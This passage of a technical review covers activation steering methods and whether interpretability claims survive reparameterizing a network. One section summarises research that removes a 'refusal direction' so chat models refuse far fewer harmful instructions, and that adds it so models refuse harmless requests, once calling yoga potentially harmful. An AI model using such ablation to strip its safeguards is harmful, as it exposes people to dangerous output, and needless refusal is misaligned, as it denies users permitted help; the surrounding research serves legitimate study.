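1. As h changes, the divergence changes at the rate μ(h) − μ(h₀).
2. At the minimum, this functional must give zero on every displacement that leaves the probe's reading unchanged.
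3. Only multiples of β do that, so μ(h) − μ(h₀) = tβ for some t.

No step uses an inner product, so the result holds in any coordinates.

The second part of the theorem concerns side effects and needs two more assumptions. The first is that the probe is exact, meaning that the probability of the target concept is the logistic function of β·h + b for every hidden state h, with a fixed offset b. The second is that the distribution factorizes by concept. The vocabulary consists of pairs of tokens that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". The off-target distribution treats each pair as a single outcome. Under factorization, the probability of a token in a pair is the pair's off-target probability times the probability of the token's gender, which is the same for all pairs.

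The total divergence then splits into two terms. The first is the divergence between the old and new concept distributions, multiplied by the total probability the original model gave to the pairs. The second is the divergence between the old and new off-target distributions. An exact probe fixes the first term once we choose the reading c, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target change.

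These assumptions are stronger than they look. Wang and colleagues prove that factorization holds exactly when every pair has the same log-odds. For example, if "mother" is six times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be six times as likely as "uncle". If this holds at the starting state and at every state with the target reading, and the probe is exact, then every pair must have the same unembedding difference, β. In real models, these differences are only approximately equal.

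Park and colleagues checked the assumption about the probe and found that it doesn't strictly hold. At the same probe reading, dual-steered states usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural hidden states did. They also argue that dual steering's advantage over Euclidean steering doesn't depend on factorization, although the proof that it minimizes off-target change does.

### Following the path in small steps

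The expected unembedding can't leave the convex shape spanned by the unembedding vectors, so μ(h₀) + tβ may correspond to no hidden state at all. The algorithm therefore follows the path in small steps:

1. Compute the Fisher matrix F(h) at the current state.
2. Solve (F(h) + αI)v = β for a displacement v, with α = 0.005.
3. Divide v by its Euclidean length, multiply it by a fixed step size and add it to h.
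4. Repeat until the target concept's probability reaches 0.9999.

The αI term and the division by length both use the Euclidean inner product, but the αI term does more damage because it changes the direction of each step. Dividing by length changes only the size of the step, so on its own, with very small steps, it would leave the method following the same path in every version of the model, at a different speed. Where the model is so confident that F is small compared with αI, v is almost a multiple of β, and the method reduces to Euclidean steering. This matters most at the start, when the prediction strongly favours the base concept and varies little along the probe. Consistent with this, the measured change in μ was poorly aligned with the probe at first and became better aligned as steering continued.

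The choice of probe can also introduce coordinate dependence. Park and colleagues tested two probes. The first, the difference between the average expected unembeddings of two groups of contexts, is a functional. The second, the difference between the groups' average hidden states, is a displacement, so adding it to μ is the kind of type mismatch that dual steering was meant to avoid.

### Tests on text and images

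The language experiments used Google's Gemma-3-4B, with contexts from the web-text collection C4. The four concepts were the changes from a base verb to its third-person, "-ing" and past-tense forms, and from an English word to French. Park and colleagues built more than 300 token pairs and kept contexts in which the three most likely tokens all expressed the same side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

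They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a CLIP model, with images in place of tokens and the caption supplying the hidden state. The concepts included colour changes in synthetic pictures, such as blue to red, and object changes in photographs, such as dog to cat. A picture of a dog with a bicycle forms a pair with one of a cat with a bicycle, while a picture of a dog and a cat together counts as neutral.

For each level of the target concept's probability, they measured three kinds of off-target change:

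- The total probability of all the pairs, which should stay constant.
- The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering.
- The change in each off-target outcome's inverse rank, weighted by its original probability. A fall from first to second place counts much more than one from tenth to eleventh.

Dual steering generally did better on all three, with either probe. In one example, the likely next words after "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" are "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", whereas Euclidean steering gave much of it to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way. When the researchers steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards "dog", Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the top result.

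Euclidean steering sometimes did about as well as dual steering on the first two measures, when the pairs' total probability stayed nearly constant anyway. This can happen when almost all the probability starts on paired tokens and the steering vector favours them over the neutral ones. It often happened when the steering vector was the difference between average hidden states, although the ranks of off-target outcomes could still shift considerably. Of the two probes, this difference is the one with the right type for Euclidean steering, so some of dual steering's advantage with the other probe may come from correcting a type mismatch. A researcher could also avoid that mismatch by adding the difference in means instead.

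### FishBack at earlier layers

FishBack, by Wang and colleagues, steers at earlier layers, using the pullback metric G = JᵀFJ. Given a probe β at the final layer, it works as follows:

1. Convert the probe into a functional at the chosen layer, q = Jᵀβ.
2. Among displacements v with q·v = ρ, find the one with the smallest predicted output change, ½vᵀGv. If G is invertible, this is a multiple of G⁻¹q.
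3. Because G is nearly singular, use (G + αI)⁻¹q instead, where α is the median positive eigenvalue of G.
4. Split the result into a part along q and a part at right angles to it. Recombine them so that the step always has the same Euclidean cosine with q, 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models.
5. Take up to 30 such steps, updating the metric and q each time.

Wang and colleagues introduced step 4 because the direction from step 3 sometimes made very slow progress towards the target. With step 4, the metric still determines which way the step turns away from q, but no longer how far.

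The two toy models with man, woman, king and queen show the effect of this if we treat the final hidden state as the layer to steer. In the first model, G⁻¹q is parallel to q, so the method steps along q and changes only gender. In the second, q is (1, 0) and the correct direction is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to q. A fixed cosine of 0.5 sets the angle to 60 degrees instead, which gives (0.5, −0.87). Steering in that direction lowers the log-odds of king over man by 0.73 for every unit it adds to the log-odds of woman over man, even before any error from regularization.

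In the residual streams of Llama and Qwen, however, the rewritings that RMSNorm allows preserve the angle in step 4, and α changes by the right factor. For a given functional q, FishBack therefore gives equivalent directions under all of these rewritings. Its result depends on the coordinates only when they are stretched, which the architecture doesn't allow in the residual stream.

### FishBack's results

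Wang and colleagues tested the same three verb changes on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered each context until the target form had 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the concept's probability, and compared side effects at each level. The baselines included Contrastive Activation Addition, Activation Addition and Inference-Time Intervention, as well as ReFT, which learns an edit to the hidden states, and Representation Surgery, which fits an affine map. They also compared FishBack with a version that replaces G with the identity matrix.

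The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
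| FishBack with the identity matrix | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The results for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through those networks, the advantage mostly disappeared. Only one of 18 comparisons in Llama and two of 18 in Qwen were statistically significant.

The comparison with the identity matrix is the most informative because it keeps the same q and procedure. It supports the claim that the metric itself helps. Another experiment replaced G with F, the metric for the final hidden state, without pulling it back. Off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's in GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times in Qwen, but the Llama results were inconclusive. So the metric has to match the layer, as the transformation rules require.

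The ratios include only cases in which both methods reached the target, and the methods' success rates differed widely. Activation Addition reached 13% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small. In Qwen, FishBack reached 68–75%, compared with 41–58% for the five published baselines and 23–36% for the version with the identity matrix.

The off-target measure also has a serious gap. Wang and colleagues remove all the concept tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compare the results before and after steering. If steering turned "maintain" into "operates" instead of "maintains", this measure wouldn't change, since all three are concept tokens. It also doesn't detect probability that moves from verbs to unrelated words if those words keep the same proportions relative to each other. Wang and colleagues accepted a context only if its three most likely tokens were all concept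 tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.7, so the part they measured has a weight of at most 0.3 in the full off-target divergence. Yet they defend the measure by saying that concept tokens carry only a small share of the probability in their test contexts.

They argue that three concepts are enough because they can prove that G⁻¹q causes the least divergence for any concept. But the proof covers only the direction from step 2 and a quadratic approximation to the total divergence. The experiments take large steps in the modified direction from step 4 and measure one part of the divergence, so other concepts could give different results.

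### Steering whole responses towards a reward

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the third method, MISVO, which instead steers a model towards responses that score well on some reward, such as the number of software tests a program passes. MISVO adds a separate vector vₜ to the final hidden state at each position t in the response, and adjusts these vectors for each prompt while the model's weights stay fixed.

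The ideal objective would be the expected reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence between the steered and original distributions over whole responses. Estimating the gradient of that divergence is noisy, because changing one token also changes the contexts for all the later ones. MISVO instead maximises

expected reward − λ · ½ Σ vₜᵀF̄ₜvₜ,

where F̄ₜ is the average Fisher matrix at position t over responses from the unsteered model. The method estimates F̄ₜ once and then keeps it fixed. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a fixed response length, the gradient of this penalty differs from that of the full divergence by an error of second order in the size of the vectors. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a small divergence after large interventions.

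MISVO's penalty doesn't depend on coordinates, since F̄ₜ transforms correctly and there is no added αI, but its optimization does. MISVO repeatedly samples responses, estimates the gradient g of the expected reward, and replaces vₜ with vₜ + η(g − λF̄ₜvₜ), where η is the learning rate. The term in parentheses is a functional, but the method adds it to vₜ, which is a displacement. If we double every unembedding vector and halve every hidden state, g doubles while the displacement needed for the same effect halves, so with the same η each step has four times the effect. Stretching only some directions would also change the steps' direction. The optimal vectors are equivalent in every version of the model, but the method stops after 16 or 32 rounds and may not reach them. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F̄ₜ would turn it into a displacement, but would also bring back the problem of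 inverting a nearly singular matrix.

Entesari and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), using a separate reward model to score the responses. They also tested three of the models on 120 programming problems from MBPP+. The baselines were Best-of-N, which samples responses from the unsteered model and keeps the best one, and AISP, which also adjusts vectors at the final hidden state. All methods used the same number of samples, and the scores are for the best response each one found.

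| Model | SHP: Best-of-N | SHP: AISP | SHP: MISVO | MBPP+: Best-of-N | MBPP+: AISP | MBPP+: MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | – | – | – |

The MBPP+ figures for AISP are from the better of its two settings. The paper counts six wins out of seven for MISVO, but one of these, Llama-3-8B on MBPP+, is a tie with Best-of-N.

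These comparisons show that MISVO is competitive at finding high-scoring responses, but they don't isolate the effect of the Fisher penalty. A smaller experiment on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B varied the penalty and measured the KL divergence summed over the tokens of the unsteered model's responses.

| Penalty | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher (MISVO) | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 |
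| Direct estimate of the KL divergence | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Squared Euclidean length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty clearly reduced the divergence compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. But the comparison with the Euclidean penalty is uninformative, because that penalty was strong enough to stop the model from changing much. A weaker Euclidean penalty might have given a similar reward and divergence to the Fisher penalty. To test whether the Fisher geometry is better, we would need to vary the strength of both penalties and compare the rewards at equal divergence. Entesari and colleagues say that their results don't establish this trade-off.

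### Measures the methods don't optimise

All three methods are designed to limit KL divergence, so a lower divergence mainly shows that the approximations work. This is useful to know because the steps are large and the theorems' assumptions hold only roughly, but it isn't independent evidence that the steering is better.

The dual steering experiments measure off-target divergence, which the theorem minimises, and a change in the pairs' total probability contributes directly to that divergence. The rank measure is somewhat more independent, because ranks can change considerably while the divergence stays small. For FishBack, the most independent result is how often it reached the target. This strongly favoured FishBack in Qwen, but in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small the version with the identity matrix reached every target, while FishBack reached only 91%.

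MISVO's evaluation includes two measures that are in neither its reward nor its penalty: how often a response repeats phrases, and how close its meaning is to the prompt's. MISVO scored about the same as Best-of-N on both, and AISP's responses were less repetitive on SHP with all four models. These measures give no sign of serious damage, but they also don't show an advantage for output-based distance. The software tests directly check something people care about, but MISVO also uses them to guide its search and choose the best response.

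The experiments on dual steering and FishBack measure effects on only the next token, so the FishBack experiments miss any delayed effects of changing an early layer. In a more independent test, the steered model would write whole passages, and readers or separate classifiers would judge whether anything besides the verb forms had changed.

### Testing a rewritten model

None of the three papers reports a test on a deliberately reparameterized model. Such a test would take little effort for dual steering and MISVO. In an untied model, we could change the final normalization gains and rescale the unembedding vectors to match, then convert the probe by the rule for functionals, run the same method on both versions and compare the steered probabilities. With a suitable probe and no regularization, dual steering should follow the same path in both versions as the steps become small, so any remaining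 difference would show how much the regularization term αI matters in practice. For MISVO, the test would show how much the results depend on a learning rate chosen for one set of coordinates.

We would learn nothing about FishBack from this test, because FishBack works in the residual stream before the final gains. Stretching the stream itself would require replacing RMSNorm, which would change the architecture.

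## Must an interpretability claim survive a rewriting of the network?

Suppose we rewrite a network without changing any of its probabilities, and the cosine between two concepts changes. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine described one parameterization of the network, and that a claim about the model itself must hold in every parameterization that gives the same probabilities. Many researchers report cosines without checking this, and some good arguments support that practice.

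### Four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues divide a claim about a network's vectors into four parts:

- A group G of changes that count as redescribing the same vectors, such as all rotations or all invertible linear maps.
- A space M of objects, with a rule for how each change in G acts on them. Displacements and linear functionals belong to different spaces because they follow different rules.
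- A procedure F that computes an object in M from the network's vectors.
- A predicate P, which is the statement the claim makes about that object.

Here φ denotes the network's vectors, g a change in G, and m an object in M. The claim must satisfy F(g·φ) = g·F(φ), so that changing the vectors and then running the procedure F gives the same object as running F and then changing the object. It must also satisfy P(g·m) = P(m), so that the statement P is equally true before and after the change. Together, these conditions give P(F(g·φ)) = P(F(φ)).

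In the claim that gender and royalty are perpendicular in the first toy model, the objects are pairs of linear functionals. The procedure subtracts unembedding vectors, and the predicate is that the dot product is zero. The procedure satisfies the first condition for every invertible matrix, but the predicate satisfies the second only for rotations, reflections and changes of scale. If the predicate were instead that two steps are equal, for example that the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen, the claim would hold under every invertible matrix.

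A claim's verdict can be the same in all coordinates even though the claim fails the first condition. For example, a ridge probe's weights are all zero exactly when the hidden states are uncorrelated with the label, so the verdict "the weights aren't all zero" doesn't depend on the coordinates. But the direction of the weights does, and a researcher might later steer with it. Yao and colleagues impose both conditions because later stages of an analysis often reuse the intermediate object.

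G must include every change that the architecture allows at that point in the network without altering the function. If two versions of the weights compute the same function, a statement that is true of one and false of the other isn't about the function. Claims about cosines between keys therefore fail this test, while claims about cosines in a residual stream with RMSNorm pass. Claims about raw lengths in that residual stream fail because the architecture allows a change of overall scale, and researchers can't avoid this by restricting G to isometries.

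Beyond this minimum, passing the test means little, because we can make almost any claim pass by shrinking G or weakening P. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it passes.

### One refusal vector, two uses

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream vectors for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They did this at every layer and at each position in the chat template after the instruction, then used validation data to choose one of the difference vectors, r.

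To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues added r to the residual stream vectors at the layer r came from. The models then refused harmless requests, and one described yoga as potentially harmful. To suppress refusal, they divided r by its length to get r̂ and replaced every residual stream vector x, at every layer, by x − (r̂·x)r̂. The models then refused far fewer harmful instructions. They conclude that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

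The two interventions use different properties of r.

| Step | Effect of doubling r | Effect of reversing r | Coordinate changes that give an equivalent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding r | A larger push | A push away from refusal | Any affine map |
| Projecting r out | None | None | Rotations, reflections and changes of scale |

Adding r depends on its length and sign. Projecting r out uses only the line through r, but requires an inner product. It also requires an origin, because adding a constant to every vector would generally change how much the projection removes from each one.

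In the toy models, adding the displacement that changes only gender, (1, 0) in the first model and (1, −1) in the second, has the same effect in both. Projecting it out of the hidden state for "Long live the" has different effects. The first model's state changes from (1, 2) to (0, 2), and the log-odds of woman over man fall from 1 to 0. The second model's state, (1, 1), is perpendicular to (1, −1), so the projection leaves it unchanged and the log-odds stay at 1.

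Rewriting the original models couldn't do this to the refusal results. The models all use RMSNorm, and both interventions give equivalent results under the rotations and rescalings it allows. Using one vector at every layer is also consistent, because a rewriting must rotate all layers the same way. The experiments therefore pass the architectural test, and Yao and colleagues accept that each operation is valid on its own.

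They object to combining the two results. The addition experiment shows that a displacement of a certain length is enough to cause refusal, and the projection experiment shows that refusal depends on information read by the functional r̂. Calling both the same "direction" uses the Euclidean inner product to identify a displacement with a functional, a step the paper doesn't state. The procedure for choosing r also scores candidates on both interventions, so even the addition experiment uses a vector selected partly by Euclidean projection.

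*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Steering with these directions produced a shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which suggests a single mechanism, but ablation showed that several refusal components remained. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all categories, together with category-specific features that shape the style of refusal.

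### The weights we actually have

A developer who monitors one deployed model with a probe may not care about rewritten versions of it. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between the trained network's vectors are facts about that network, and those facts may be all the developer needs.

People do rewrite networks in practice. QuaRot, for example, rotates a model's vectors to store them at lower precision. This rotation preserves cosines in the residual stream, but a probe fitted to the original model gives wrong readings unless someone rotates its weights too.

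Findings about one network can also become outdated quickly. Lee and colleagues contrast interpretability with physics, where the universe doesn't change while researchers gather evidence for a hypothesis. A language model may be obsolete within a few years, and results about it may not hold for its successor. They argue that a claim about linear representations is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

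One of their examples shows that the choice of feature can matter even when the choice of coordinates doesn't. Linear probes on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but accuracy reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". An invertible linear change of coordinates wouldn't affect the accuracy of the best linear probe, so a claim can be invariant to such changes and still depend heavily on how the researcher describes the feature.

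### The same function, computed differently

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a network computes its function, so they have to distinguish between some networks that compute the same function. One network might multiply two-digit numbers by looking up memorized answers, while another multiplies digit by digit and carries. If a researcher finds carry digits only in the second network, those digits aren't a property of the function, but they help explain how that network multiplies, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

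This is a good argument against requiring a claim to hold in every network with the same outputs. It has less force against Yao and colleagues, who require a claim to survive only those rewritings that apply the same transformation to the vectors for every input and all starting weights. Multiplying all the keys in an attention head by a matrix qualifies, but replacing a lookup table with long multiplication generally doesn't.

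Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse doesn't seem to create a new mechanism, just as a shop that starts counting eggs in dozens still works out the bill by multiplying quantities by prices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) write in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this change "does not appear to change how the network operates", but they argue against making similarity measures invariant to it.

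The theorems about networks with equal output probabilities cover only the final hidden state. Such networks may work quite differently at earlier layers, so requiring claims about those layers to hold in every such network would rule out much of what mechanistic researchers are trying to find.

### When a measure ignores too much

Kornblith and colleagues compare the activations of two networks on the same inputs. They argue that a similarity measure should stay the same when the activations are rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, but not under every invertible linear map.

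Their first reason is the small-sample result that Yao and colleagues cite, which has a short proof. Let X be a table with n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per dimension, and let Y be a table of the same size for another network. Suppose that p is at least n and that the rows of each table are linearly independent.

1. Add p − n further rows to each table so that both become invertible square matrices, X₊ and Y₊.
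2. Let A = X₊⁻¹Y₊, so that X₊A = Y₊. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y.
3. A measure that ignores invertible maps gives X and XA the same similarity to any third table Z, so it gives X and Y the same similarity to Z too.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers of image networks have more neurons than there are training examples. To compare those layers, a measure that is unchanged by every invertible map would need more inputs than the network was trained on.

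Their second reason is that training by gradient descent depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose we fit a linear regression to two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, starting from weights of zero. With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the remaining error in each weight by 1 minus half the feature's variance. After ten steps, the first weight has reached 99.9% of its final value and the second only 5%. If we first multiply the second feature by 10, both weights reach 99.9%. Rotating the features would not have changed the fitted function.

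This shows that scale matters while a network is learning, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion that similarity measures should ignore only rotations. Most language models are trained with Adam, which treats rotated versions of a model differently, so by the same argument a measure for these models shouldn't ignore rotations either. How a network learned is also a separate question from what it computes now, and only the first depends on the optimizer.

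Kornblith and colleagues' third reason is empirical. They trained two image networks from different random initializations and found that the first two principal components of an intermediate layer were similar. Euclidean distances between inputs depend mostly on the large components, so those distances were similar too. They add that such distances have practical uses, such as transferring the style of one picture to another. A measure that is unchanged by every invertible map scores two networks that match only in their large components the same as two that match only in their small ones.

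Nielsen and colleagues argue instead that a similarity measure should ignore exactly those transformations that leave the model's likelihood unchanged. At the final layer, multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix A should therefore make no difference to the measure if the unembedding vectors are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, but should count as a change otherwise.

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a measure of this kind. Suppose two contexts have hidden states (1, 2) and (2, 1) in one model and (5, 0) and (0, 1) in another. An invertible matrix maps the first pair to the second, so a measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps can't distinguish the two models. But if both models have the toy model's original unembedding vectors, the log-odds of woman over man are 1 and 2 in the first model and 5 and 0 in the second. A measure based on log-odds detects this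 difference and still gives the same result in every rewriting.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Kornblith and colleagues want to compare what training produces at any layer, while Nielsen and colleagues want a measure they can relate to the output distribution. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim to have found the right measure, and they say that extending their analysis to earlier layers would require new identifiability results.

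### A precedent from flat minima

A similar dispute about the weights has gone on for years. Researchers call a minimum of the training loss flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. Several studies found that networks at flat minima performed better on new data, and some researchers proposed flatness as the explanation.

Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, gave two objections. The first uses a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by it leaves the network's function unchanged. Take a network with one neuron, an input of 1 and positive weights a and b, so that its output is ab. If the correct output is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function,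 but the curvature is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that this rescaling can make almost any minimum in a ReLU network as sharp as we like.

Their second objection is that describing the same weights with different parameters also changes the curvature. If the loss is 2θ², its curvature is 4. In terms of ψ = 2θ, the same loss is ½ψ² and its curvature is 1. They conclude that flatness means little unless a researcher specifies the parameters, and that it needs a more careful definition.

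Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply to the second objection. Comparing curvatures in different directions requires a metric G on the weights, which most researchers assume to be the identity and omit from the formula. In the one-parameter example, G is 1 for θ. A step of 1 in ψ is a step of only ½ in θ, so G is ¼ for ψ. The curvature divided by G is therefore 4 in both descriptions.

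Kristiadi and colleagues multiply the matrix of second derivatives, H, by G⁻¹, the inverse of the metric. If J is the Jacobian of the change of parameters, H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, so G⁻¹H becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. This works for any metric. Researchers had often chosen the Fisher metric because it gives results that don't depend on the parametrization, but they show that the Euclidean metric does too if we transform it correctly, so invariance alone is no reason to prefer one over the other.

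Their reply doesn't answer the first objection, and they leave symmetries to future work. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two points in the same parameterization, so there is nothing to convert, and the Euclidean metric still gives curvatures of 2 and 100.

Converting the inner product along with the vectors recovers the original angles, but only if we know the matrix A used to rewrite the network. If we had only the rewritten network and used the Euclidean inner product, we would get different angles from a researcher who used it on the original, even though we had both stated which inner product we used. The whitened inner product and the Fisher metric avoid this problem.

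### Three positions on one cosine

We could hold a claim about cosines to at least three defensible standards: that it survive a rewriting of the network, that it specify an inner product, or that it hold across separate training runs. A good test case for these standards is the claim in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The paper compared its 11 refusal directions by cosine similarity and grouped them into clusters. The directions for refusals on grounds of safety or content policy were closer to one another than to the directions for refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

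**Invariance.** In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the clusters survive every rewriting that the architecture allows, because none can change a cosine. They would not survive if the vectors were keys, or if we required the claim to hold in networks with a different normalization formula. For example, suppose two safety directions are (3, 1) and (3, −1) and a capability direction is (1, 2). The cosine between the safety directions is 0.80, and the cosine between the first safety direction and the capability direction is 0.71. Dividing every first entry by 3 changes these values to 0 and 0.81, so the first safety direction is now closer to the capability direction than to the other safety direction.

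**A declared inner product.** The claim passes if the researcher says the cosines are Euclidean and names the layer and model. If we divide the first entries by 3 and convert the inner product to match, the cosines are still 0.80 and 0.71. But another researcher could declare a different inner product and find different clusters, and both would be right. Yao et al. think stating the choice is still useful because it makes a vague disagreement precise. They cite the dispute over whitening between Park et al. and Golechha et al., which becomes a question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. The researcher still has to justify the choice, such as by the role of Euclidean length in RMSNorm or the effect of a displacement on the output.

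To test stability across training runs, the researcher would train several models from different random seeds, compute the 11 directions in each and check whether the same clusters appear. The networks would not need to be aligned first, because each cosine compares two vectors from the same network. Models fine-tuned from one base model would be weak evidence, because they keep nearly all of its coordinates. If the clusters reappeared, they would reflect the training process and the data, not just one network. They might still come from the optimizer. For instance, if Adam gave every model a few extreme coordinates, these could raise the same cosines in every run.

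Arditi and colleagues have evidence of this kind for a different claim. Their interventions worked in all 13 models, from five model families, so the method's success isn't specific to one training run. We can't tell from this whether the cosine between two particular refusal directions would be similar in each model.

Passing the first test doesn't imply passing the third, or vice versa. In Nielsen and colleagues' two-dimensional image classifiers, an invertible linear map can reverse the order of the image clusters around the origin but can't otherwise change it. This order therefore satisfies even the strictest form of invariance, yet it differed between training runs. The large principal components that Kornblith and colleagues found in both of their networks recurred across training runs but would change if we stretched the coordinates.
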